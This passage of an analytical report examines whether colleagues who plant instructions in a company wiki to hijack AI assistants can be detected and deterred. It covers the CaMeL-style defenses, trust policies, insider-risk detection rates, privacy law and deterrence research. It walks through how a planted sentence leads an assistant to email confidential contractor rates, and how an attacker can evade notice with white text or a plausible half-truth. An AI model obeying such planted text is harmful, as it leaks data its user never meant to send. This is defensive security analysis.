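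Peters-Gill and colleagues looked at systems in which one agent gives work to others. In their example, an attack succeeds even though each agent runs CaMeL correctly. A user asks for a summary of job applicants. One agent reads the database, which contains a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent passes the summary to a third agent, which sends messages. The third agent treats the coordinator's message as its user's request, so it trusts the planted instruction and emails the applicants' details to an outside address.

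The proposed fix, multi-CaMeL, passes data and instructions between agents in separate fields. Across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance work, CaMeL reduced task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL's extra fields reduced it by about three more points. These experiments used no policies on where data may go, so they measured only whether planted text could add steps.

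*SAFE-Mem* (2026) applies the same idea to stored notes. It limits a sentence's authority according to the channel through which the sentence arrived, and only a person's endorsement can raise that authority.

### Mara's sentence under three policies

Suppose Tom's company installs software of this kind. The software asks Tom before a tool call changes or sends anything, unless the context is trusted. The company still has to decide which text to mark as trusted.

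| Trusted text | Instruction on a stranger's web page | Mara's sentence on the open wiki page | Tom's question about invoices | A shared runbook that Tom wants his assistant to carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything a staff account wrote | Needs Tom's approval | Mail goes out | Answered | Runs |
| Only what Tom wrote | Needs Tom's approval | Needs Tom's approval | Answered | Needs approval for each step that changes something |
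| Pages that only approved people can edit | Needs Tom's approval | Needs Tom's approval | Answered | Runs if no open page is in the context |

Under the first policy, the software protects Tom from a stranger's text only until a colleague pastes it into the wiki. Mara's sentence is labeled trusted, so if the model follows it, the software sends the rates without asking for confirmation.

The check on recipients could still stop the theft, but only if the company requires it even when the context is trusted. In Kolluri and colleagues' design, a tool that sends data out may run if the context is trusted or if all recipients may read the data. Costa and colleagues explain that a trusted context can override the recipient check because the disclosure is then presumably intentional. That holds when Tom asked for the message himself, but if the company trusts every colleague's text, the software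 treats Mara's intention as Tom's.

Requiring both conditions would block the message no matter who is trusted. It would also stop Tom's assistant from sending the rates to a new auditor until someone gives the auditor access to them. It wouldn't help if Mara's sentence asked the assistant to delete a folder, because a deletion has no recipient. A compulsory check is still worth having for finance files. It should also cover saving to shared folders and calendars, which some attackers in the APEX-Harm tests by Yang and colleagues used to collect information inside the company.

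The second policy doesn't limit Tom when he asks about invoices, because he wants only an answer, and Costa and colleagues don't count a reply to the user as an action with consequences. It becomes a problem when he wants his assistant to act on a colleague's words, for example by booking the meeting Ravi proposed. A yes-or-no question is enough to handle a meeting, but not a document whose steps can't be predicted.

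### The runbook that is meant to give instructions

A runbook is a shared document that lists the steps of a routine job. Suppose Tom tells his assistant to carry out the finance team's ten-step runbook for month-end payments. Under the second policy, he gets up to ten approval requests every month.

Endorsing the document in Prudentia's way reduces the ten approvals to one, but makes a malicious step easier to miss. If Mara has added a step that sends the rates to the project mailbox, separate approvals would show Tom that message just before it goes out. With a single endorsement, he would find the step only by reading the whole runbook carefully, including any white text. He is more likely to examine a strange message closely than a document he has used for two years.

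The third policy uses the sets of possible authors. Let W be everyone who could have edited any text in the assistant's context, and let D be the people whom the company permits to direct a particular action. The software runs the action only if

W ⊆ D.

If only Tom and Ravi can edit the runbook, and the company lets both direct month-end payments, then W = D = {Tom, Ravi} and the assistant can work through all ten steps. This matches the distinction in *IH-Benchmark*, because the runbook's authority comes from the company's decision, not from its text. D can also differ between actions. The runbook's editors might be allowed to direct payments below a certain amount but not the sending of personnel files.

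The policy fails easily when the assistant also reads an unrelated page. If the search returns the open invoice page, which all 1,000 employees can edit, W contains all 1,000 and the software stops every step. Researchers call this label creep. *Sightline* (2026) tries to reduce it by estimating which inputs influenced a tool call and dropping the labels of the others. In a test with a policy like that of FIDES, it let none of 34 attack calls through. The estimate is not a guarantee, since it kept the necessary labels in almost all of the attack cases but not every one. A simpler remedy is to load only the runbook when Tom asks for it and keep other pages behind placeholders.

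Having fewer editors also means fewer accounts that can do harm. If one account in a thousand is hostile or hijacked, as assumed earlier, the chance that at least one of two editors is a problem is 0.2%, compared with 63% for the whole company. The policy doesn't stop Ravi or an intruder using his account. It also doesn't help if Ravi's assistant copies a planted instruction into the runbook, because the text then carries Ravi's label. Preventing that requires software that keeps the original label when text is copied, as multi-CaMeL does between agents.

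Mara may also be the right person to maintain part of the runbook, since a contractor often knows best how contractors submit their invoices. Excluding her would make the document worse, but letting her edit it directly gives her sentence authority over Tom's assistant. The company could instead let her propose edits that take effect only after Tom or Ravi accepts them, much as GitHub's "merged" level depends on someone accepting a change into the main version and not on who proposed it. An attack would then have to get past a person checking one changed sentence, which is much easier than checking a whole page. Corrections would be slower, and some people would probably start keeping their procedures on an open page instead.

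Even an approved runbook can contain a wrong bank account number. Costa and colleagues' stricter option requires trusted values as well as a trusted context, so Tom would have to confirm an account number that came from a page outside the approved set. If the wrong number is in the runbook itself, he would not be prompted to confirm it, and only a check with the supplier would reveal the mistake.

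## Whether identity makes an attack easier to detect

A company can trace and punish an attack only if someone notices it. The fourth premise of the accountability argument is that someone will, and the earlier illustrations used an untested probability of one half for it. Tom has no reason to complain, so another person or some software has to notice either Mara's edit or the message sent from Tom's account a week later.

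### What the company can check about each writer

A company's mail system can tell that a stranger's email came from outside, and can mark it, hold it back or keep it away from assistants before anyone reads it. A colleague's text never passes through this filter, but the company knows much more about the writer, including their role, the pages they usually edit, the hours they work and the changes they have made before. If a colleague who works days and doesn't usually edit payroll pages rewrote one at two in the morning, the page and the time would stand out whatever they wrote.

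This history matters because the wording of a text is weak evidence of an attack. Nakibly and Babo (2026), in *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, matched 3,721 suspicious phrases against a month of GitHub issues, pull requests and comments. After they removed text by repository owners and output from AI review tools, 116 of the remaining 123 candidates were false alarms. Many were ordinary English or security discussions that quoted an attack.

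Hidden text is a better clue, but it is also common. Among about 143 million GitHub items, Nakibly and Babo found 4.9 million containing text that human readers don't see, and 43 attacks, or about 114,000 items with hidden text for each attack. Even hidden text written for AI agents was usually harmless, since about two thirds of it came from projects coordinating their own agents.

Another approach is to check for a second author. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a detector that compares the writing style of neighbouring passages in a document, because a planted instruction often interrupts someone else's prose. The detector ignores texts under 100 tokens, and the style of a wiki page with ten editors changes anyway, so Mara's sentence would not stand out.

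### A baseline for each account

Insider-risk software turns an account's history into a baseline, a running estimate of what is normal for that account, and scores departures from it. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework Combining Multi-Agent Simulation, Layered SIEM Correlation* (2026) uses a moving average that gives recent days more weight:

new baseline = α × today's count + (1 − α) × old baseline.

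Suppose Mara normally edits six pages a day, with a standard deviation of two, and her baseline gives each new day a weight α of 0.1. If she edits nine pages today, she is 1.5 standard deviations above normal, and her baseline rises to 6.3. A planted sentence adds only one edit, or half a standard deviation, so counting edits would not reveal it.

The same framework also trains a model for each role to detect unusual combinations of behaviour, and compares people's data exports with those of colleagues in similar jobs. An accountant who exports a thousand invoices at the end of the month is less likely to trigger an alarm if other accountants do the same.

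Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, also flags pairings that the software has never seen, such as a person using a new application. On a wiki, this could be Mara editing a page that is new to her. People do new things all the time, so one of Canale's methods gives less weight to signals that occur often, then combines them into a risk score for each person:

w = s / (1 + f/10)

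new risk = 1 − (1 − old risk) × (1 − w)

Here s is the strength of the signal, between 0 and 1, and f is how many times per day that kind of signal fires. The software raises an alert when the risk reaches 0.7 and either two different signals agree or a single one has a weight of at least 0.5.

If 200 people a day edit a page that is new to them, even the strongest such signal has a weight of 1/21, or about 0.05. It would take 25 such signals in quick succession to reach 0.7, but Mara needs only one edit.

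Canale's risk score also halves every six hours. Tom asks his question a week after the edit, so Mara's score has halved 28 times and almost nothing remains of it when his assistant sends the rates. A longer half-life would preserve more of the score but also cause more false alarms, which rose from 9.7 to 120 a day when Canale raised the half-life from one hour to 24.

The message might trigger an alert if Tom has never sent anything to the project mailbox, but the alert would be about Tom. In *OrgForge-IT*, Flynt (2026) tested ten language models on a similar problem in a simulated company. In one scenario, an attacker phones an employee and then logs in to that employee's account, so the login appears under the victim's name. The better models cleared the victim, while the others detected the attack but misjudged the victim's part in it.

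### Detection rates on simulated and real logs

Canale tested several methods on CERT r4.2, a widely used set of simulated company logs. The logs cover 17 months of activity by about 1,000 invented employees, 70 of whom turn malicious. The software learned what was normal from the first 30 days of logs.

| Method | Insiders found | False alarms per day |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences of actions | 100% | 12,399 |
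| Baseline for each account | 89% | 291 |
| Combined signals, linked across people and devices | 47% | 5.4 |
| Combined signals for each person | 46% | 1.5 |
| Outlier model | 17% | 23 |

Finding nearly nine in ten insiders produces almost 300 false alarms a day, while finding about half produces a handful. *From Hype to ROI* (2026) reports that the median organisation receives roughly 100 security alerts of all kinds per day, and the largest receive close to 1,000.

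The methods did far worse when Canale tested them on real data, 58 days of login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. The records include 169 cases of activity by a red team, which plays the part of an attacker. The account baselines found 37% of the cases but raised 32,000 false alarms a day. Only one alert from any method found red-team activity without exceeding 100 false alarms a day, and it covered 19 of the cases. The records contain only logins, so the software couldn't check a suspicion against a second source, as a company with wiki, mail and chat logs could.

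Neither test includes an attack like Mara's. Flynt points out that the CERT data contain no Slack threads, tickets or wiki pages, and the red team at Los Alamos did not plant text for AI assistants. The omission matters because Canale found that detectors generalise poorly to new kinds of attack. In another simulated company, the best system found 97% of the kinds of attack that existed when Canale tuned its rules, but 30% of the kinds added later.

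Real logs are scarce because they record what real people do. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) includes one dataset from a working company. The company's head of security had to approve it, and only the researchers can use it.

A language model can read the alerts and dismiss the harmless ones. In Canale's simulated company, this removed about 90% of the false alarms but also left 31% to 44% of the detected attacks with no alert. The problem was worse when attackers wrote plausible cover stories into the logs, such as a ticket number or a claim that another team had authorised a debugging tool. A colleague like Mara has a clear advantage here, with a real ticket and project to cite.

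A Microsoft detection agent got better results on real data, but its task was easier. Customers judged 80.1% of 1,088 alerts from the agent to be correct, according to *GenAI-Driven Threat Detection with Microsoft Security Copilot* (2026). The agent investigates incidents that other tools have already flagged, so attacks are much more common in its input than in a list of wiki edits. The figure also doesn't count attacks the agent missed.

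### 24,000 false alarms for each attack

The rarity of attacks limits any detector that checks every edit. Suppose that a large company's staff make 40,000 edits a day, one edit in 60 working days is malicious, and the detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless edits. Over those 60 days it checks 2.4 million edits and raises 24,000 false alarms for the one attack. Even if it never misses an attack, the chance that a given alarm is real is

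1 / (1 + 24,000) = 0.004%.

The detector is right about 99% of harmless edits, but there are so many of them that the false alarms make the attack hard to find. Security researchers call this the base-rate problem.

One attack in 60 working days is about four a year, which is probably an overestimate. Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) reports an average of 6.3 incidents by malicious insiders per organisation, but it counts every kind of attack and includes only organisations that had already had a serious insider incident. If planted text accounts for a small part of these incidents, there are several times more false alarms per attack than this rate implies.

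Test data make the problem look easier because attacks make up a larger share of them. In Flynt's simulated company, about one record in 27 was part of an attack. *A Bayesian Correlated Equilibrium for Early Insider-Threat Detection* (2026) uses a later version of the CERT data, in which five of 4,000 users are malicious. In the wiki example, one edit in 2.4 million is part of an attack.

Identity is most useful here for reducing the number of edits to check. The company could check only edits by people who don't normally work on a page, and only when more privileged users' assistants read that page. This might leave, for example, 0.5% of all edits.

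| | Every edit | Unfamiliar author, page read by a more privileged user's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Edits checked in 60 working days | 2,400,000 | 12,000 |
| False alarms | 24,000 | 120 |
| False alarms per day | 400 | 2 |
| Work at ten minutes per alarm | 4,000 hours | 20 hours |

Checking every edit would occupy more than eight full-time analysts. In practice nobody would do it, because overloaded analysts often ignore alerts or switch off the rules that produce them, as *Risk Averse Alert Prioritization for IDS Using Subnormal Gaussian Fuzzy Models* (2026) notes. To cut false alarms to 120 without narrowing the search, the detector would have to wrongly flag no more than one harmless edit in 20,000.

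A check that covers only edits by unfamiliar authors misses a colleague who attacks from their own pages. If Mara maintains the page on contractor invoices, she is its most familiar author, so the software never checks her edit. She could also become a familiar author of another page by correcting its spelling for a few weeks. An outsider can't build this kind of history without first getting an account.

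New pages are another gap, because they have no usual authors to compare Mara with. Yang and colleagues found that planted instructions worked much better in a new file than in an existing one. If the company treats every author of a new page as unfamiliar, the 0.5% grows quickly. The check also needs a record of which pages each assistant reads, and the logs have had missing entries.

The effect on the accountability argument can be estimated roughly. Suppose that half of colleagues' attacks fall within the narrower check and that the detector catches 47% of those, the best rate Canale achieved on the CERT data with few false alarms. If nobody notices the attack in any other way, the chance of noticing is 0.5 × 0.47, or about 24%. With the 94% tracing rate from AgentTracer and an even chance of proving intent,

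P = 0.94 × 0.235 × 0.5 = 11%,

so the attacker's loss would have to be about nine times the gain, instead of a little over four. The 50% is invented and the 47% comes from simulated staff who weren't planting text, so the true figure could well be lower.

### Colleagues and assistants who notice

People find more insider wrongdoing than software does, at least in fraud. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members about cases they have solved. In ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), tips led to the discovery of 43% of 2,402 cases, and 55% of the tips came from employees. Automated monitoring of transactions and data led to the discovery of 3%, and surveillance 2%.

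For Mara's sentence, the equivalent of a tip is a colleague who reads the page and asks why anyone would send contractor rates to a project mailbox. Ravi, the accountant, would know that this is wrong, but a new employee would take it for a procedure. If each reader has a chance c of noticing and reporting it, the chance that at least one of n readers does so is

1 − (1 − c)ⁿ.

If c is 2%, the chance of detection is 45% for a page with 30 readers before Tom's question and 2% for a page with one reader. Mara would therefore prefer a page that people rarely open but that an assistant's search will find. If she writes the sentence in white text, c is close to zero however many people read the page.

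Assistants could notice too. If an assistant that refuses a planted instruction also reports the page, every failed attempt puts the attacker at risk. Suppose that each time an assistant reads the page, it reports the sentence with probability r and obeys it with probability s. If the readings are independent, the chance that a report comes before the first success is

r / (r + s).

If r is 20% and s is 2%, the formula gives 91%. A popular page would therefore be a bad place for an attack, because dozens of assistants might read it before Tom's does. If only Tom's assistant retrieves the page, it is read once and the chance of a report is 20%. The readings are also less independent than the formula assumes, since colleagues usually have the same assistant and it may misjudge the sentence the same way every time.

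Hidden text also weakens these reports. Copilot reads Word documents without their formatting, so it can't detect that a passage was invisible to people, which would have been the strongest sign of an attack. If it does warn Tom about the page, he may open it, see nothing odd and dismiss the warning.

An assistant may also have little reason to suspect an instruction that seems to belong to the task, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues. Even the auditing agent that Ahn and Chang tested missed many of an insider's false claims.

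Companies can defend against hidden text without detecting it. Nakibly and Babo replayed the 43 GitHub attacks against five models. One small, fast model carried out 19% of them, and none worked once the researchers stripped the hidden comments. A company that gives assistants only what a human reader would see forces every attacker to write in plain view. This blocks hidden text equally well whether a stranger or a colleague wrote it, but it helps more against colleagues because other staff can then read what they wrote.

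### How long insider incidents take to find

The median fraud in ACFE's survey lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. The survey ran from July to September 2025, and each investigator described the largest case they had investigated since January 2024. Only completed investigations with an identified perpetrator counted. The survey omits frauds that nobody discovered, so the real median is probably longer. But the largest cases may have lasted longer than ordinary ones, which would make the survey's median too long.

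Frauds by owners and executives lasted a median of 23 months, compared with eight for those by ordinary employees. Surveillance and automated monitoring found few cases but found them sooner, after six and seven months respectively, compared with 12 for tips. ACFE's figures can't show that monitoring caused the faster detection, because software may catch the frauds that are easier to spot.

Fraud is also an imperfect comparison for a planted sentence, because someone who submits false invoices does so repeatedly, and each invoice is another chance to get caught. Mara needs the list of rates only once. If nobody notices the message within a few days, nothing else may draw attention to it.

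The Ponemon Institute found that insider incidents took an average of 67 days to contain. This figure does not measure the time to discovery. Only 13% of incidents were contained in less than 30 days. The study covered 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations, and DTEX, which sells insider-risk software, paid for it. More than half of the incidents resulted from carelessness, and 27% involved malicious insiders.

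SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), a news article about IBM's annual study of data breaches of all kinds, gives an average of 183 days to identify a breach and another 64 to contain it. ACFE's median time to detect fraud is about twice the average time to identify a breach. The two surveys measure different kinds of incident, so this doesn't prove that insiders are harder to find than outsiders, but the figures don't suggest that having an attacker's name on file leads to quick discovery.

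A long delay in detection also undermines the earlier premises. If a company that uses Gemini discovered a theft after 12 months, the log entry showing that Tom had used the assistant that day would no longer exist.

### What monitoring costs the staff

Better detection requires recording and scoring what employees do, and the law in many countries limits this. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a risk score attached to Mara's account is personal data. The company needs a legal basis for it, usually a legitimate interest in security that outweighs the effect on staff. Consent is rarely enough, because employees can't easily refuse their employer. The company must collect only the data it needs for its purpose and delete the data when that purpose ends. It usually has to assess the risks in writing before it starts systematic monitoring. The GDPR also restricts fully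 automated decisions that seriously affect people, so a company generally can't dismiss Mara just because of her score.

In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of an employee whose company had read his private messages on an account he had opened for work, then dismissed him. It did so partly because the Romanian courts had not checked whether the company had told him in advance how far its monitoring would go. National labour law can add further conditions. In Germany, the works council, which represents the staff, has a right of co-determination when an employer introduces technology for monitoring behaviour or performance. US employers have much more freedom, though New York State requires them to give new employees written notice of electronic monitoring.

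Under these rules, a company can more easily justify checking edits by unfamiliar authors on a few sensitive pages than profiling everyone's working habits. The long delay before discovery is a reason to keep more data, however, because a company that wants to investigate after 12 months needs a year of records about people who have done nothing wrong.

Monitoring also affects the people it covers. In a 2022 meta-analysis of 70 samples of workers, Siegel, König and Lazar found that electronic monitoring was associated with slightly more stress, slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, each with a correlation of around 0.1, and had essentially no relationship with performance. Most of this research concerns performance monitoring, not security monitoring.

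False alarms are a more direct problem. If the company in the base-rate example has 10,000 employees, checking every edit would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms per person every 60 working days. Even the narrower check would send analysts 120 harmless edits for each real attack. If analysts questioned whoever made each flagged edit, people might stop correcting pages outside their own area, and the wiki would get worse.

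Staff who resent monitoring may report less. Employee tips uncovered about 24% of ACFE's cases. Surveillance and automated monitoring together uncovered 5%, even though between 45% and 60% of the victim organisations in six of its eight regions already had some form of proactive data monitoring. If monitoring cut employee tips by a fifth, the number of cases missed would roughly equal the number that monitoring uncovered.

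## Whether being identifiable deters colleagues

Even if a colleague reports Mara's sentence and the company traces it to her account, the company must still show that she meant the theft to happen. The threat of a penalty would stop her only if the penalty she expects outweighs the value of the list. She makes that estimate before she edits the page, with only a rough idea of her chances of being punished.

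### A chance of about 6%

In the order of an investigation, the chance that a successful attack ends in a penalty is

P = noticed × traced to the text × tied to the account × tied to the person × intent shown.

As before, each factor assumes that the earlier steps succeeded, and the values are rough estimates based on the evidence so far. Noticing gets 0.3, a little above the 24% estimated for software alone, because colleagues also report things. Tracing gets 0.6, because few companies store everything the best methods need. Linking the edit to an account gets 0.95. Linking the account to a person gets 0.7, because people share accounts, intruders steal them, and agents write on employees' behalf. Intent gets 0.5.

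P = 0.3 × 0.6 × 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 6.0%

The attack is then not worthwhile only if the potential loss is nearly 17 times the gain. If seeing the rates helped Mara negotiate an extra $5,000, the potential loss would have to be about $84,000.

| What the company improves | Chance of a penalty | Loss needed, as a multiple of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.0% | 16.7 |
| Every edit leads to an account | 6.3% | 15.9 |
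| Every edit leads to an account, and every account to one person | 9.0% | 11.1 |
| Tracing reaches the 94% of AgentTracer's tests | 9.4% | 10.7 |
| The company notices twice as many attacks | 12.0% | 8.4 |

Because the factors multiply, raising one of them from p to 1 multiplies the overall chance by 1/p. For a factor that is already 0.95, that is a multiplier of only about 1.05, so perfect logging of accounts would barely change the result. Even if the company always knew who wrote what, the overall chance would be only 9%, and doubling the chance of noticing would raise it more.

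### Proving intent

Davis Lu left better evidence of intent than Mara would. According to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network*, Lu was a software developer at a company in Beachwood, Ohio. The Hacker News' *Kill-Switch Malware* (2025) identifies the company as Eaton, which makes power management equipment. After a 2018 reorganisation reduced his responsibilities, Lu planted code that crashed servers, and he deleted co-workers' profile files. He also wrote a "kill switch" that would lock out every user if the company disabled his account, and named it "IsDLEnabledinAD", for "Is Davis Lu enabled in Active Directory", the company's directory of accounts.

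The kill switch went off on 9 September 2019, when the company put him on leave, and affected thousands of users. Investigators found that he had searched for ways to hide processes and delete files quickly. A jury convicted him in March 2025 of intentionally damaging protected computers, and in August a court sentenced him to four years in prison, almost six years after the lockout.

Code that locks everyone out when one man loses his account has no innocent purpose, but a sentence about where to send contractor rates could have one. Mara can say that it describes how her own project works, and this kind of accidental contamination does happen. To rebut her, the company would need other evidence. It might find interaction records under her name showing that she first tried several versions on her own assistant, or it might find that she opened the project mailbox minutes after the message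 arrived.

Hiding the sentence in white text would almost prove intent, but it would also make the sentence much harder to notice. Suppose hidden text lowers the chance of noticing from 0.3 to 0.1 and raises the chance of proving intent from 0.5 to 0.9. P falls from 6.0% to 3.6%, so hiding the sentence is still safer for Mara. If she instead writes a visible sentence that is true of one project, and the chance of proving intent falls to 0.2, P is 2.4%. With these invented values, a plausible half-truth is her safest choice.

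How much the company has to prove depends on the penalty:

| Penalty | What the company or prosecutor must show |
|---|---|
| Removing editing rights, or not renewing a contractor | Usually nothing about intent |
| Dismissing an employee in the US | Usually nothing about intent, since most employment is at will |
| Dismissing an employee for misconduct in the UK | A genuine belief in the misconduct, on reasonable grounds, after a reasonable investigation |
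| Criminal conviction for theft of data or sabotage | Intent, beyond reasonable doubt |

Mara is a contractor whose contract is up for renewal, so the company can let it lapse without proving anything. The last factor does not apply to that penalty, so her risk of it is 12%.

Under the low standard, though, a contractor who made an honest remark would also lose the renewal. If accidents outnumber attacks, most of the people the company penalises will be innocent. Punishing accidents also weakens the deterrent, because people who expect to be punished for honest mistakes gain less by staying honest.

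### Write access under US and UK law

The main US statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers people who obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding their authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate for money. The Court held that he had not exceeded his authorised access, because he was entitled to use the database, even though he used it for an improper purpose. Under this ruling, a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them.

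Mara is not allowed to see the list of rates, so a prosecutor could argue that she used her wiki account to obtain it. Her lawyer could answer that she opened only a wiki page, and that the assistant opened the list with Tom's valid rights. US courts do not appear to have decided whether steering another person's assistant counts as access.

Sabotage fits the statute better. The offence in Lu's case is knowingly sending a program, information, code or a command, and so intentionally causing damage without authorisation, which includes making data unavailable. If Mara's sentence led Tom's assistant to delete a folder she had no right to delete, her valid login would be a weak defence.

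The wording of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 fits Mara's theft more closely. A person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to secure or enable access to data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The offence doesn't depend on whose account opens the file. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with ten for impairing a computer.

British courts have also read permissions narrowly. In 1999 the House of Lords considered the case of an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts beyond those assigned to her. It held that permission to see some data does not extend to other data of the same kind. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), where a former employee had flooded a company with emails, the High Court held that a company's implied consent to receive email does not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. By similar reasoning, permission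 to edit a wiki may not cover an edit meant to hijack the assistants that read it.

The law therefore covers people with write access, more clearly in the UK than in the US. But prosecutors in both countries would have to prove what Mara intended, and a login helps less with proving intent than with any other factor.

### What a stranger risks

An outsider who plants the same sentence in an email can use a false name and may live in a country that will not extradite them. They have no job at the company to lose, so a failed attempt mainly wastes their time, and they can keep trying. If each email has an independent 2% chance of working, 100 emails give an 87% chance of at least one success.

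Attacking repeatedly is much riskier for a colleague than attacking once. If each successful attack has a 6% chance of leading to a penalty, ten have a 46% chance of leading to at least one penalty, and the real chance is probably higher because a pattern makes intent easier to prove. Being identifiable is therefore a stronger reason not to attack repeatedly than not to attack once, but Mara needs only one attack.

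Insiders remain a substantial source of security breaches even though they have to log in. *Going beyond deterrence*, a 2022 paper on computer abuse by insiders, summarizes other studies and puts their share at "nearly a third to half of major security breaches". Only some of these insiders are hostile. If the 27% malicious share from the Ponemon Institute's survey applies here, malicious insiders account for roughly 9% to 14% of major breaches, although the two figures count different kinds of incident.

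Insiders seem to cause a minority of breaches, but a large share for so small a group, since a company may have 1,000 employees and face attackers anywhere in the world. The accountability argument would predict that outsiders cause more breaches in total, but the figures can't show how much of the difference comes from deterrence and how much from the number of outsiders.

### Certainty and severity of punishment

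In the test P × L > G, doubling the chance of a penalty has the same effect as doubling its size. But the criminologist Nagin reviewed the evidence in *Deterrence* and concluded that the certainty of being caught deters crime more than the severity of the punishment.

Several of the studies he considers most convincing use a sudden change in the penalty:

- In Florida, offenders face much harsher courts from the age of 18. Lee and McCrary found no significant drop in offending at that birthday.
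- Hjalmarsson found that young men put their risk of jail for car theft 5.2 percentage points higher once they reached adulthood in law, but found no convincing evidence that they offended less.
- California's "three strikes" law threatened people who had two serious convictions with at least 25 years for a third. Helland and Tabarrok found arrest rates about 20% lower in this group than among similar people with one such conviction.

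In an experiment on unpaid court fines, many people paid when they faced a near-certain jail term for not paying, even though the term was short. Nagin interprets this to mean that a penalty has to be unpleasant, but that making a long sentence longer adds little deterrence.

Nagin also suggests that being caught matters so much because a person who is arrested can lose standing with family, friends and employers, whatever the court decides. This supports the accountability argument, because a colleague, unlike a stranger, has a reputation at work to lose. But he points out that the certainty of punishment is a product of conditional probabilities, such as the chance of arrest and then of conviction, so a long list of penalties in the staff handbook can't make up for rarely detecting misconduct.

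Deterrence depends on how likely people think they are to be caught. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, finds that perceived certainty matters most, but describes deterrence as a costly way to achieve minor gains in compliance. Complete logs won't stop Mara if she believes that nobody reads the wiki's history, but she may give up the plan if she wrongly believes that the security team checks every edit.

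### Theft in 392 restaurants

Restaurants provide a good test of whether being identifiable is enough to deter theft. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants in five US chains. Servers recorded every order in a system that put their name on the bill, but some still stole, for example by taking a customer's cash for a drink and then moving that drink to another table's bill.

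The chains then added Restaurant Guard, software that searches these records for theft and sends managers a weekly report naming the servers involved. The vendor installed it on different dates at different restaurants, following its own schedule rather than how much staff stole. The researchers could therefore compare each restaurant before and after installation with others that did not have the software yet. The vendor also ran the software on older records, so the researchers knew about thefts that managers had never seen.

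After the software was installed, the theft it could identify fell by 22%, or about $23 per restaurant per week. The reduction grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although not every restaurant was in the data for that long. Weekly revenue rose by $2,975, or about 7%. Most of the change came from existing staff behaving differently, a conclusion that Pierce and colleagues kept in the version published in 2015.

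The records had always identified employees, who had always risked dismissal. The change was that somebody began checking the records. Managers still rarely fired anyone, since training new staff is expensive and they would have had to replace a large share of their employees. Many simply told staff that the software was in place. This is strong evidence that the certainty of being caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment, and it suggests that a company's audit logs deter little if nobody reads them.

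The result is also a reason not to expect too much deterrence, because 78% of the identifiable theft continued. The software flagged only blatant cases, so some servers may have switched to subtler methods, though the rise in revenue makes it less likely that this explains the whole drop in theft. Servers steal repeatedly, as invoice fraudsters do, so a weekly report probably deters them more than it would deter someone planning a single edit.

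Two experiments show limits to how well monitoring deters misconduct. In *Monitoring, Motivation and Management* (2002), Nagin, Rebitzer and colleagues varied how closely a call centre checked its staff, who could raise their pay by inventing donations. A significant share cheated when it was profitable, but many did not respond to the level of checking. Whether they responded depended partly on how well they thought the employer treated them. In *The Spillover Effects of Monitoring*, researchers hired students to identify euro coins and monitored the quality of their work. The monitoring had no effect on theft, and 10% of the students stole. Monitoring one kind of conduct evidently doesn't deter another, so monitoring logins may not deter colleagues from planting text.

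### Employees and security rules

Studies of office security are more numerous but weaker. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications from 2000 to 2022 on whether sanctions make staff follow the rules. Of these, 49 rely only on what employees reported about themselves, often their intentions in an imagined situation, and a person planning a theft is unlikely to disclose it in a questionnaire.

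A 2019 meta-analysis by Cram, D'Arcy and Proudfoot found medium effects, between 0.30 and 0.50, for both the certainty of detection and the severity of punishment. If these are correlations, they account for 9% to 25% of the differences between people. D'Arcy, Hovav and Galletta surveyed 269 computer users at eight companies for *User Awareness of Security Countermeasures and Its Impact on Information Systems Misuse*, and found that perceived severity did more to reduce misuse than perceived certainty.

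Most of this research concerns ordinary rule-breaking, such as personal internet use, rather than attacks. The listed study closest to the case of a disgruntled colleague, by Lowry and others in 2015, found that neither the certainty, severity nor speed of sanctions significantly influenced computer abuse by people reacting to their employer. Posey and others found in 2011 that monitoring was associated with more abuse.

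Hensel and Kacprzak (2021) used records of actual behaviour, which few studies do, and found that punishing some employees for breaking company rules also changed the behaviour of unpunished colleagues. The effect lasted throughout the three months of data, but the study had no control group.

The largest set of studies is the 183 that Liu, Zhang and colleagues combined in *Understanding the Effects of Formal and Informal Controls*. They found that self-control and coworkers' expectations generally improved compliance more than formal rules and sanctions did, and more consistently across countries and settings. Formal rules helped partly by shaping those expectations. Being identifiable may therefore deter Mara mainly because she would have to face Tom and Ravi, and it would deter her less if she worked remotely and had never met them.

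### Identified people who acted anyway

Lu's employer knew who he was, and he put his initials in the code. Tian Keyu, an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, was also known to his employer. In October 2024, ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of an AI model (Fortune, 2024). It alleged that Tian had tampered with the project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the company allocated resources, according to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024). ByteDance told Tian's university and sued him for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million, which Insurance Journal (2024) describes as unusual for a case against an intern.

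Tian repeatedly denied the accusation, so the case is weaker evidence than a conviction would be. It does show how uncertain the penalty can be, because a paper with Tian as first author won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in December 2024.

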